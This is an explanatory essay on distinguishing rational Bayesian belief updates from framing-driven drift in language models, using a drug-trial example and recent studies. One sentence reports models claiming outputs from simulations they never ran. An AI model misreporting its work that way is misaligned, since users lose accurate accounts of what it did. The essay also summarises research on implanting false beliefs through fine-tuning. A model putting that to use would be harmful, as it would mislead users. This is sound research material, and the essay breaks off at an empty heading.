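# Telling evidence-based belief change from framing-driven drift in AI reasoners

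## Beliefs, evidence and presentation in a language model

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is and writes its answers by picking from those continuations, so its answers depend on what the text already contains. If a user adds a clinical trial to the prompt and asks whether a drug works, the model will often answer differently than it would have without the trial, which is usually what the user wants. But models also change their answers when someone rewords the same facts, puts them in another kind of document, or repeats them. Both kinds of change look alike in the output, where the probability of an answer rises or falls. Telling them apart depends partly on experiments and partly on the older question of what counts as a good reason to change one's mind.

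### A drug trial

Suppose a user asks a model whether a new drug works, and the model gives the claim that it does a credence of 0.30. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The model then reads a report of a trial in which patients on the drug did better than patients on a placebo. How far the credence should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If such a trial would produce this result 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Information is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio differs from 1. The report's typeface would be the same whether or not the drug works, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the credence.

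Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The credence before the evidence is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If the prior probability that the drug works is 0.30, the probability that it doesn't is 0.70, so the odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/(12 + 7), or about 0.63.

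The same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 0.30 by 33 percentage points but a prior of 0.90 by only about 7, because odds of 9 to 1 become 36 to 1. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracks models on a logarithmic scale, where a given piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting point (a ratio of 4 adds about 6 decibans). Every model in that study gave the true outcome a higher probability after 16 pieces of evidence than before seeing any. The most responsive model, a version of Qwen3, also had the worst accuracy score, so a large response to evidence does not show that a model is updating well.

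The drug case has a right answer only because the example stipulates the likelihood ratio, which real reports don't provide. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for medical answers, gives full marks, without requiring numbers, to a response that combines prior plausibility with the direction and strength of the new evidence and does not count related findings twice. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday sentences that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening a conclusion. Across 15 model set-ups, the probabilities moved in the marked direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The annotators had marked only the direction, so Jhang does not say whether the shifts were too large or too small.

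### The same trial, presented four ways

Now keep the trial and change the input.

- The prompt contains the report twice, word for word.
- A short story retells it: a doctor reads the results to her sister over dinner, figures and all.
- The wording goes from gains to losses, so that "80 of 100 patients recovered" becomes "20 of 100 patients did not recover".
- The report carries the name of a leading expert on the disease.

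May any of these take the credence beyond 0.63?

Repetition is the reappearance of content that the model has already read. If the model counted the pasted copy as a second trial, it would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 48 to 7, and its credence would rise to 0.87. A second, independent trial with the same result would justify that increase, but a copy seems to justify none. The short story changes the genre, or kind of text. Trial reports, news items and stories have different conventions about what the writer vouches for, and in a story an invented doctor can quote an invented trial. The switch from recoveries to failures is a change of framing because it redescribes what appears to be the same content. If the new description changes the reader's judgment or choice, that change is a framing effect.

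The expert's name adds information that the bare report lacked, but how much depends on the expert. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works out a simple case. A source states that an event has probability *s*, and the reader, who has no other evidence, thinks the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise uninformative. The reader should then assign the event a probability of *rs* + (1 − *r*)/2. If the source states 0.90, a reader with complete trust arrives at 0.90, a reader who gives the source an 80% chance of being right arrives at 0.82, and a reader with no trust stays at 0.50. The reader therefore needs some estimate of *r* to determine how much weight to give the statement.

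Models respond to differences of this sort. Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 set-ups, "Someone said that" moved the probability 2 to 9 points less. This could be sensible caution about hearsay, but caution does not explain why, in several set-ups, it also made the probability move the wrong way more often. A change in credence is drift when nothing the model learned or worked out justifies it.

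### What "belief" means for a model

All of this assumes that a language model has credences that can change. Whether it has them in the sense that people do is an open question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judged it plausible that such states exist but found the evidence inconclusive. Belief in the full philosophical sense also has a standard of correctness, which *Are language models rational?* (2024) takes to be truth. On this view, a false belief is defective, but a false supposition made for the sake of argument need not be.

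Research on drift can use a weaker notion than belief. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers borrows the definition of belief from interpretivism, the view that a system believes whatever its behaviour is best interpreted as expressing. According to Congdon, Chalmers offers this definition only as a stipulation and does not judge whether the model has a mind.

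Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this thin sense of belief into a test. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, between 0 and 1, could predict the replies. For highly capable models it could, ranking the replies correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For weak models it did much worse. So saying that a model has a credence of 0.30 in the drug means that it mostly answers and chooses as something with that credence would. If a model's replies show no such pattern, it has no belief in this sense that could drift.

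### Reading a credence off a model

Researchers measure a model's credences in three main ways. They can ask whether the drug works and look up the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token (a word or a piece of one). They can ask the model to state its credence as a number. Or they can offer it a choice and infer the credence from what it chooses. For example, a bet that wins two points if the drug works and loses one point if it does not is worth taking at any credence above one third. A model that maximizes expected points should therefore decline the bet before reading the trial report, when its credence is 0.30, and accept it afterwards, when its credence is 0.63.

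In a perfectly coherent reasoner the token probability, the stated number and the choice would agree. In language models they often do not.

Keeling and Street point out that token probabilities apply to strings of text, not to propositions as credences do. "Yes", "Probably" and "It does" can express much the same opinion and split the probability between them. The probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the output is. If "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds, from 3:7 to 9:49. The probability of "Yes" then falls to about 0.16 without any new evidence about the drug.

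The text in front of the answer can matter even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and recomputed the token probability of each answer after different prompts. For the same answers, the average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability. This complicates the study of belief change, because adding a trial report to a prompt also changes the text in front of the answer, and part of the resulting change in probability may have nothing to do with the drug.

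A model's stated number is a single draw from a random process, and it depends on how the question is asked. When Jhang asked for one estimate, models often answered at the ends of the scale, where more evidence in the same direction cannot move the number. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced such answers in all 15 set-ups. The stated number also reflects more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) locates part of it in the model's internal activity at the line break after the answer. That activity accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain.

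Models' choices differ most visibly from their stated confidence when wrong answers carry large penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, with one point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. At a penalty of 10 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence exceeds 10/11, about 0.91. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67. Like the other models, it almost never abstained, and its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time.

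A model's decision sometimes contains information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, also knowing the decision would not help predict the true diagnosis. Their statistical test found that it did help for every pairing of model and medical task. Adding the decision cut prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

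Stronger models are more consistent. In Smolin and Wilder's data, one stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when a decision was framed as a bet than when an equivalent decision was framed as a probability threshold or a pair of error costs. This gap had largely disappeared in the strongest models. The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results may be partly due to the task, since a model can have a strong habit of answering questions but no comparable habit about kidney screening.

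Stated beliefs and actions can also shift by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral and safety questions. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 25% of its stated beliefs and 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 had changed 55% and 41%. An experimenter who measures only stated beliefs or only actions may miss a shift or overestimate it.

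### Change in context and change by training

In the drug case, the model changes its answer because of text in its prompt, which is called in-context updating. Its weights, the numbers set in training and shared by all its conversations, do not change, so a new conversation starts again from 0.30. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected texts, alters the weights, so a credence that it changes can appear in later conversations even when the prompt contains no trial report. In the terms of *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), what the context held has become a memory in the weights.

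A language model can defend a belief more reliably when it learned it through fine-tuning than when it was given it in a prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in a Llama model, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F. When the prompt contained such a fact, the model used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often dropped it when told to apply scrutiny or when a second model argued against it. After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true, the model usually defended it, unless the fact flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

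Training can also change how a model treats its context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes". They found that when an ordinary model goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as the source. They then fine-tuned a model on documents about some ten thousand invented facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. On simple questions about new facts, the share of replies that relied on the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% to 86%.

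Trained beliefs can generalise poorly. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail to answer "Who is A's son?", and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that, across various datasets, models generalised better from material in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it.

A belief formed in context is specific to one conversation, and to some extent to one line of reasoning within it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning preceded them. Geng and colleagues found that extended reading also shifts models' stated opinions.

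### Five views

If the trial report justifies a move from 0.30 to 0.63, five views differ on what would justify a further move, say to 0.70, after the story, the loss wording or the expert's name.

On the Bayesian view, a model should change its credence by exactly as much as the likelihood ratio of what it has learned requires. On the coherence view, a model should never be able to predict from its current beliefs which way its credence will move on average. On the invariance view, equivalent descriptions should produce the same credence. On the information view, a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can be evidence, so a credence may respond to it. On the reasoning view, an argument can justify changing a credence even if it adds no new evidence.

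## The Bayesian view: move as far as the evidence warrants

On the Bayesian view, a change of credence is rational if and only if it equals conditionalization on the total evidence. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning E, equals the old credence in H conditional on E:

new P(H) = old P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

In the drug example, H is "the drug works" and E is "the trial favours the drug". Before reading the report, the model gives H and E together a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The probability that the drug does not work but the trial favours it is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The total probability of E is therefore 0.38, and the probability of H given E is 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, the same answer the odds gave.

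A model that reads the trial report also learns who wrote it, what kind of document it is and how the writer phrased it, and these details are part of its total evidence. Each detail should change the model's credence if it is diagnostic given everything else the model has learned, and should leave the credence unchanged if its likelihood ratio is 1. Ignoring a diagnostic detail is as much a mistake as responding to an undiagnostic one. The Bayesian view therefore doesn't treat any kind of feature as suspect in advance. Wording, genre and repetition may warrant a change in credence in one case and not in another. A second report, for example, counts for less if its writer relied on the first.

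Some consequences of Bayes' rule can be tested without knowing any likelihoods. For example, updating on two reports gives the same result in either order. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses this in a test set that shuffles the evidence from the first four rounds of an interaction. The shuffling should not change a Bayesian model's final recommendation.

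### Why conditionalize?

One argument for the rule uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a reasoner considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and so will pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that returns exactly 1.

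A diachronic Dutch book consists of bets made at different times. Suppose a bookmaker knows that a reasoner plans to move from 0.30 to 0.70, not 0.63, if the trial favours the drug.

1. Before the trial, the reasoner sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if the drug works. The price is $63.16, and they cancel the sale if the trial does not favour the drug. The reasoner expects to take in 0.38 × $63.16 = $24 and to pay out 0.24 × $100 = $24, so the price is fair.
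2. The reasoner also pays $2.60 for a ticket worth $6.84 if the trial favours the drug. This is fair too, because 0.38 × $6.84 = $2.60.
3. If the trial does favour the drug, the reasoner, now at 0.70, buys a $100 ticket on the drug for $70.

If the trial favours the drug, the two $100 tickets cancel out and leave a loss of $6.84. The side bet pays back that $6.84 but cost $2.60, so the reasoner is $2.60 down. If the trial does not favour the drug, only the side bet counts, and the reasoner loses the same $2.60. If the reasoner had planned to move too little, the bookmaker could have swapped sides on the two $100 tickets and still sold the reasoner a side bet, of a suitable size, that pays if the trial favours the drug.

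The bets only serve to show that the reasoner values the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at both $63.16 and $70. However, the argument applies only to plans, because a bookmaker who cannot foresee the jump to 0.70 cannot set up the first two bets. This limit matters less for a language model than for a person, because an experimenter can run a copy of the model on the report in advance and see how its credence changes.

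Another argument is about accuracy. Suppose the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. If the reasoner plans to adopt credence *q* when the trial favours the drug, that part of the plan has an expected penalty of

0.24(1 − *q*)² + 0.14*q*².

The expected squared error is lowest when *q* equals the conditional credence, 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Any other value adds 0.38 × (*q* − 0.63)², so a plan to move to 0.70 adds about 0.002. This is a small amount, but by the reasoner's own credences, the plan will on average end up further from the truth.

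Both arguments require the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, discusses a clock without minute marks, which a viewer can read only to within a minute. At 20 past, the viewer learns that the time is between 19 and 21 past, and at 21 past, that it is between 20 and 22 past. When alternatives overlap like this, conditionalization can lead to a sure loss and does not in general maximize expected accuracy. The possible exact texts of a prompt do form a partition, since a model receives exactly one of them.

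The statistician Arnold Zellner further defended Bayes' rule in 1988 on the grounds that, by his measure of information, every other rule loses some. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) replies that Bayes' rule is unique in this way only because of the measure he chose. If we represent information with possibility functions instead of probabilities, a different rule is the one that conserves it. Zellner's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that beliefs should be probabilities.

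### Testing a model against its own likelihoods

An experimenter usually does not know the correct posterior for a real trial report, but can still elicit a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior. If the model conditionalizes, the posterior must follow from the other two by Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study sycophancy, the tendency to give a user's opinion more weight than it deserves.

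Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, turned the idea into a single score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). One of their examples concerns novelists. The prior is how probable the model finds "Jane Austen", compared with "Charles Dickens", as the end of "My favourite author is". The evidence is a phrase such as "subtle irony" after "I prefer reading". The likelihoods are the probabilities of that phrase when the text has already named one author or the other, and the posterior is the probability of each author once the text contains the phrase. For two candidates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*:

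expected update = log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)]

observed update = log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)]

BCC = the correlation between expected and observed updates.

The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the actual change in log odds. Under exact conditionalization the two are equal. Imran and colleagues measured each probability in a separate instance of the model, so the model could not adjust one answer to match another. They had GPT-4o write material in ten categories, each with at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, which produced 6,460 comparisons. They tested models from five families, all without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

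Every model scored above zero, and larger models generally scored higher. The coefficient was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters (weights) and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.906. The largest model had only about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the much larger assistants now in use.

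### What the choice of metric changes

An earlier abstract by Imran and colleagues reported the opposite, that larger models were less coherent. That version measured error as the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates. Two invented models show how the two metrics can disagree.

| | Expected updates | Observed updates | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
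| Model A | +2, −2, +4, −4 | +1, −1, +2, −2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Model B | +0.2, −0.2 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.16 | −1 |

Model A always moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should, while Model B always moves in the wrong direction but makes tiny errors because its likelihoods are so close to even. B is therefore a much better Bayesian by the error metric. Imran and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a model gives every word the same probability, so its expected and observed updates are both zero and its error score is perfect. Larger models tend to make more definite predictions, so their errors can be larger.

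The correlation avoids this problem but ignores the size of the updates, so Model A has a perfect correlation even though it does not conditionalize. The slope of observed against expected updates does reflect size. It should be 1, but it was below 1 for every model Imran and colleagues tested, which means that none of them moved as far as their own likelihoods implied. The slope for the large Qwen model was only 0.48, so its log odds typically moved about half as far as they should have. The study is still good evidence that the updates of larger models line up better with their likelihoods.

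The score also depends on the order of the questions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery before answering, it put the probability that the doctor had performed the surgery at 100% in all 210 sessions. When it made those estimates afterward, its median answer was 95%. The evidence about the two people was the same, so at least one of these answers does not match the model's likelihoods.

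Separate conversations produce even larger conflicts. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's critics' rating reaching one threshold or a higher one. Across separate conversations, the answers broke a basic law of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a law in 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B did so in one scenario out of 30. An experimenter therefore must choose between two imperfect tests. Separate conversations prevent a model from adjusting its answers to agree with each other, but they may measure three slightly different states of belief. A single conversation removes that problem but lets the model calculate its posterior from numbers it has just written down.

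### Tasks with a known posterior

When an experimenter invents the world that the evidence comes from, Bayes' rule gives a definite answer for how far a belief should move. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional proteins, gave models the prior and a full description of how each experiment's results depend on the protein's class, and asked for the posterior as results came in. Models without reasoning (the step-by-step working that newer models can write before answering) diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments. They finished with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, newer models were nearly exact. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly without tools, and models sometimes reported the output of simulations they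 had never run. Gemini matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run Python code.

Current models can apply Bayes' rule when given the likelihoods. But when a user shares a trial report, the model must also judge how probable that report would be if the drug did not work.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence one conversational turn at a time and measured their beliefs along the way. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips with *h* heads is (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*), so three heads in four flips give 4/6, or 0.67. The models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

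Even the way the flips were divided among messages affected the error. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. The number of flips in a message has nothing to do with the coin, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and on the Bayesian view these differences are drift.

In another task, the models read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, with the titles hidden. They had to work out which of four types the user was and predict the user's rating of one more film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the Bayesian one, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 100 means no overlap.

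| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for rating forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models came closest to the Bayesian answer about the user, but their rating forecasts were among the furthest from the Bayesian forecast. Some gap was unavoidable because the models saw only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, but this does not explain why the forecasts got worse as the inference about the user got better. A model can apparently update one belief fairly well without carrying the change over to another belief that depends on it.

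*BayesBench* also tests the effect of style directly. A simulated user told the models about 100 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Each story was told neutrally, defensively or with self-blame. The experimenters assigned the style, so it was unrelated to the readers' verdict. Average error did not differ significantly between styles when cases with guilty and innocent writers counted equally. However, this average could hide a bias towards the writer, which raises the error in guilty cases and lowers it in innocent ones. Samanta and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a live conversation with a plain presentation of the same facts. The conversation moved models towards the writer's side, but the average error changed little for most of them.

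Long interactions can also weaken updating. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) adapted the BCC to repeated games in which a model has to work out what kind of opponent it faces. They decoded beliefs from the models' internal activity and took the expected updates from the rules of the game. By round 10, the coefficient had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

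### Superconditioning

All these tests compare a shift in credence with evidence that someone has already described. Without that description, we can tell almost nothing from the shift about whether it was rational. This is the most serious objection to using the Bayesian view as a test for drift, and it rests on a theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982.

Suppose a model's credence in the drug rises from 0.30 to 0.60 because someone has rewritten the question in florid prose. This looks like a clear case of drift. Now add a proposition S to the model's set of possibilities and assign these probabilities:

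| | S true | S false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Drug does not work | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

The right-hand column is the model's original opinion. Conditional on S, the probability that the drug works is 0.21/0.35 = 0.60, which is the model's new opinion, so the shift exactly matches conditionalization on S. In the table, S has a probability of 0.70 if the drug works and 0.20 if it does not. This likelihood ratio of 3.5 was chosen to produce the new opinion, and the calculation is the same whatever S means.

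The same construction, called superconditioning, works for almost any shift. With finitely many possibilities, the only condition is that any possibility with zero probability before the shift still has zero probability after it. A shift from 0.01 to 0.99 after a change of typeface can meet this condition.

Huttegger gives reasons to take propositions like S seriously rather than dismiss them as tricks. People often learn things they cannot put into words, as when they form an opinion about the colour of a chair in a dim room. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose engineer sees its probabilities shift for no apparent reason. At the level of its machine language, the automaton is conditioning on propositions that the engineer cannot access. Similarly, a language model's internal activity might register some property of the text that bears on the drug but that no experimenter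 has a name for.

Huttegger also proves a result that limits the objection. If a reasoner could end up with any of several posteriors, conditionalization on a partition can represent the whole set only if the prior is a weighted average of them. In the table, S raises the credence from 0.30 to 0.60, so the absence of S must lower it, to 0.09/0.65, or about 0.14. If florid prose raises the credence to 0.60, plain prose leaves it at 0.30, and there are no other possibilities, the weighted average exceeds 0.30 unless florid prose has no chance of appearing. Conditionalization can therefore fail to represent a set of possible shifts even when it can represent each one alone. The coherence view builds on this result through a principle called Reflection.

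A belief change can be representable without being rational. Huttegger describes two possible posteriors, each of which assigns 90% probability to the reasoner having the other. Both are plainly defective, but a suitable prior makes them representable. He therefore treats representability as at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

### Who specifies the evidence

The Bayesian can reply that the evidence must be specified in advance. If an experimenter says before the test what the model will learn and how strongly that bears on the drug, nobody can invent S afterwards to excuse the result. People can also inspect the specification and ask whether its content is worth conditioning on. But the verdict still depends on who writes the specification.

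The coin and protein tasks give the firmest verdicts because the experimenters set every probability and tell the model what it needs to know, but they test reasoning only about artificial worlds. Jhang's everyday sentences are labeled only with the direction in which belief should move, so they can show that a model moved the wrong way but not that it moved too far. In the Reddit task, the experimenters knew that style was irrelevant because they had assigned it, but the models didn't. If a model had learned from human conversations that guilty people sound defensive, it might have been reasonable for it to respond to style.

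*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) needs a less detailed specification. The evidence is that a source has proposed one particular answer to a question. The model's log odds for that answer against a rival are then fitted as

final log odds = (1 + *a*) × earlier log odds + effect of the proposal.

In Bayes' rule, *a* is 0. If *a* is not 0, the odds between two answers that the source never mentioned also change. Unless the source's mistakes are more likely under one of those answers than the other, its proposal has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so the change is unwarranted. The experimenter can detect this change without knowing how reliable the source is.

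The remaining option is to use the model's own likelihoods to specify the evidence, as the BCC does. This works for ordinary text and does not require the experimenter to define style, but the model's likelihoods may be bad.

### Coherent updates from absurd likelihoods

A model can update just as Bayes' rule requires and still do what most people would call a clear case of drift. Suppose it treats florid prose as 3.5 times as probable when the drug works as when it doesn't. Reading florid prose then raises its credence that the drug works from 0.30 to 0.60, as its likelihoods require. Its observed and expected updates match, no bookmaker can exploit it, and by its own credences the update improves its expected accuracy.

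Real models sometimes have extreme likelihoods. In the hospital study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. A model that updated on this ratio would become certain that the person was the doctor, whatever its prior, and no later evidence could lower that credence.

Updating faithfully on bad likelihoods can also make a model less useful. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on tasks that depended on the resulting beliefs, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. If so, training a model to be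 more coherent could make its answers worse.

A strict Bayesian can answer that the fault lies in the model's starting probabilities and that the change itself was rational. That is consistent, but it excuses the kind of change that a drift test most needs to catch. A better standard requires accurate likelihoods as well as conditionalization. Suppose someone collects 100 reports on drugs that turned out to work and 100 on drugs that did not, all with similar trial results, and finds florid prose in 30 of each. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the style should not move the credence. If the counts are 30 for the drugs that worked and 20 for those that did not, the ratio is 1.5, which justifies a move from 0.30 to 0.39 but not to 0.60. Counting like this requires knowing which drugs worked, so it loses the advantage of testing a model without ground truth. When a question has no comparable past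 cases, counting cannot settle a disagreement about what florid prose indicates.

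## The coherence view: no change you could have predicted

To judge a shift from 0.30 to 0.60, a Bayesian has to know what the model learned. On the coherence view, an experimenter doesn't need to know this and can look instead at how credences change over time. A reasoner that expects the coming evidence to raise its credence in the drug already has a reason to raise it and should do so now. If it waits, and its credence then rises on average as it expected, something other than learning caused the rise.

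### Reflection

The statistician Michael Goldstein argued for a version of this principle in 1983, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen named it Reflection a year later. In its expectation form, present credence must equal the expected value of future credence:

P(H) = E[new P(H)].

This follows from conditionalization in two lines. If the model will learn exactly one of the propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, and will conditionalize on it, then (with Σ for the sum over all of them)

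E[new P(H)] = Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ)

= Σ P(H and Eᵢ) = P(H).

Before reading the trial report, the model assigns a probability of 0.38 to a favourable result, which would raise its credence in the drug to 0.63. It assigns 0.62 to an unfavourable result, which would lower its credence to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. The average of 0.63 and 0.10, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.30, the model's current credence. So the model can predict that its credence will change a lot, but its expected net change is zero.

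Van Fraassen's own formulation is conditional, and it is stronger:

P(H | new P(H) = *r*) = *r*.

A model that obeys this treats its later self as an expert. If it learned today only that its credence in the claim about the drug would be 0.63 tomorrow, it would move to 0.63 today. A model that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence must also obey the conditional form. Each piece of evidence that would take it to 0.63 gives the claim a probability of 0.63, so the average over all those pieces is also 0.63.

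When a reasoner updates many times, Reflection makes its successive credences *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything learned up to time *t*] = *p*ₜ.

A gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets has the same property.

### Drink, drugs and forgotten dinners

Suppose a woman plans to drink heavily tonight and knows that by midnight she will be 0.95 confident that she can drive home safely. Reflection seems to require her to be just as confident now, while she is sober, which is absurd. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples in the literature into six types. One involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Being about to take the drug gives a person no evidence about whether they can fly.

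Another case involves forgetting. A diner eating spaghetti is practically certain that she is eating it. She knows that she will later forget this meal but remember that she eats spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so her credence that she had it tonight will fall to 0.10. She should not lower it while the plate is in front of her. Language models are routinely in the same position. A model's credence in the drug is 0.63 after it reads the trial report and will predictably be back at 0.30 in the next conversation, which won't include the report, but that is no reason to lower it in this one.

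In another case, a traveller's credence drops even though she forgets nothing. Monks toss a coin to decide whether she goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories with memories of mountains. She goes through the mountains and remembers them correctly, but once she arrives she can no longer rule out the sea route, so her credence that she came through the mountains drops from 1 to 0.5.

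These cases also cast doubt on conditionalization, because van Fraassen defended Reflection with almost the same diachronic Dutch book argument that others use to defend conditionalization. If that argument supports a bad principle, it is suspect wherever it is used. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) says such arguments are so controversial partly because they appear to prove too much.

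Briggs replies that the two Dutch books expose different faults. Someone who plans to violate conditionalization is incoherent. The woman who expects to be drunk has perfectly sensible credences, one of which is that her later credences will be bad, and Briggs calls this self-doubt. Briggs therefore limits Reflection to reasoners who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, and gives everyone else a corrected formula:

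P(H | new P(H) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

Here *D* is the amount by which the reasoner expects *r* to exceed what her evidence will support, which is in effect the drift she expects of herself. Suppose your friend Persi is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows and think he will guess if he doesn't, but he is so eloquent that you will end up certain of whatever he says. Given that you end up certain of heads, the probability of heads is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, so *D* is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

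### Reflection as a test of learning

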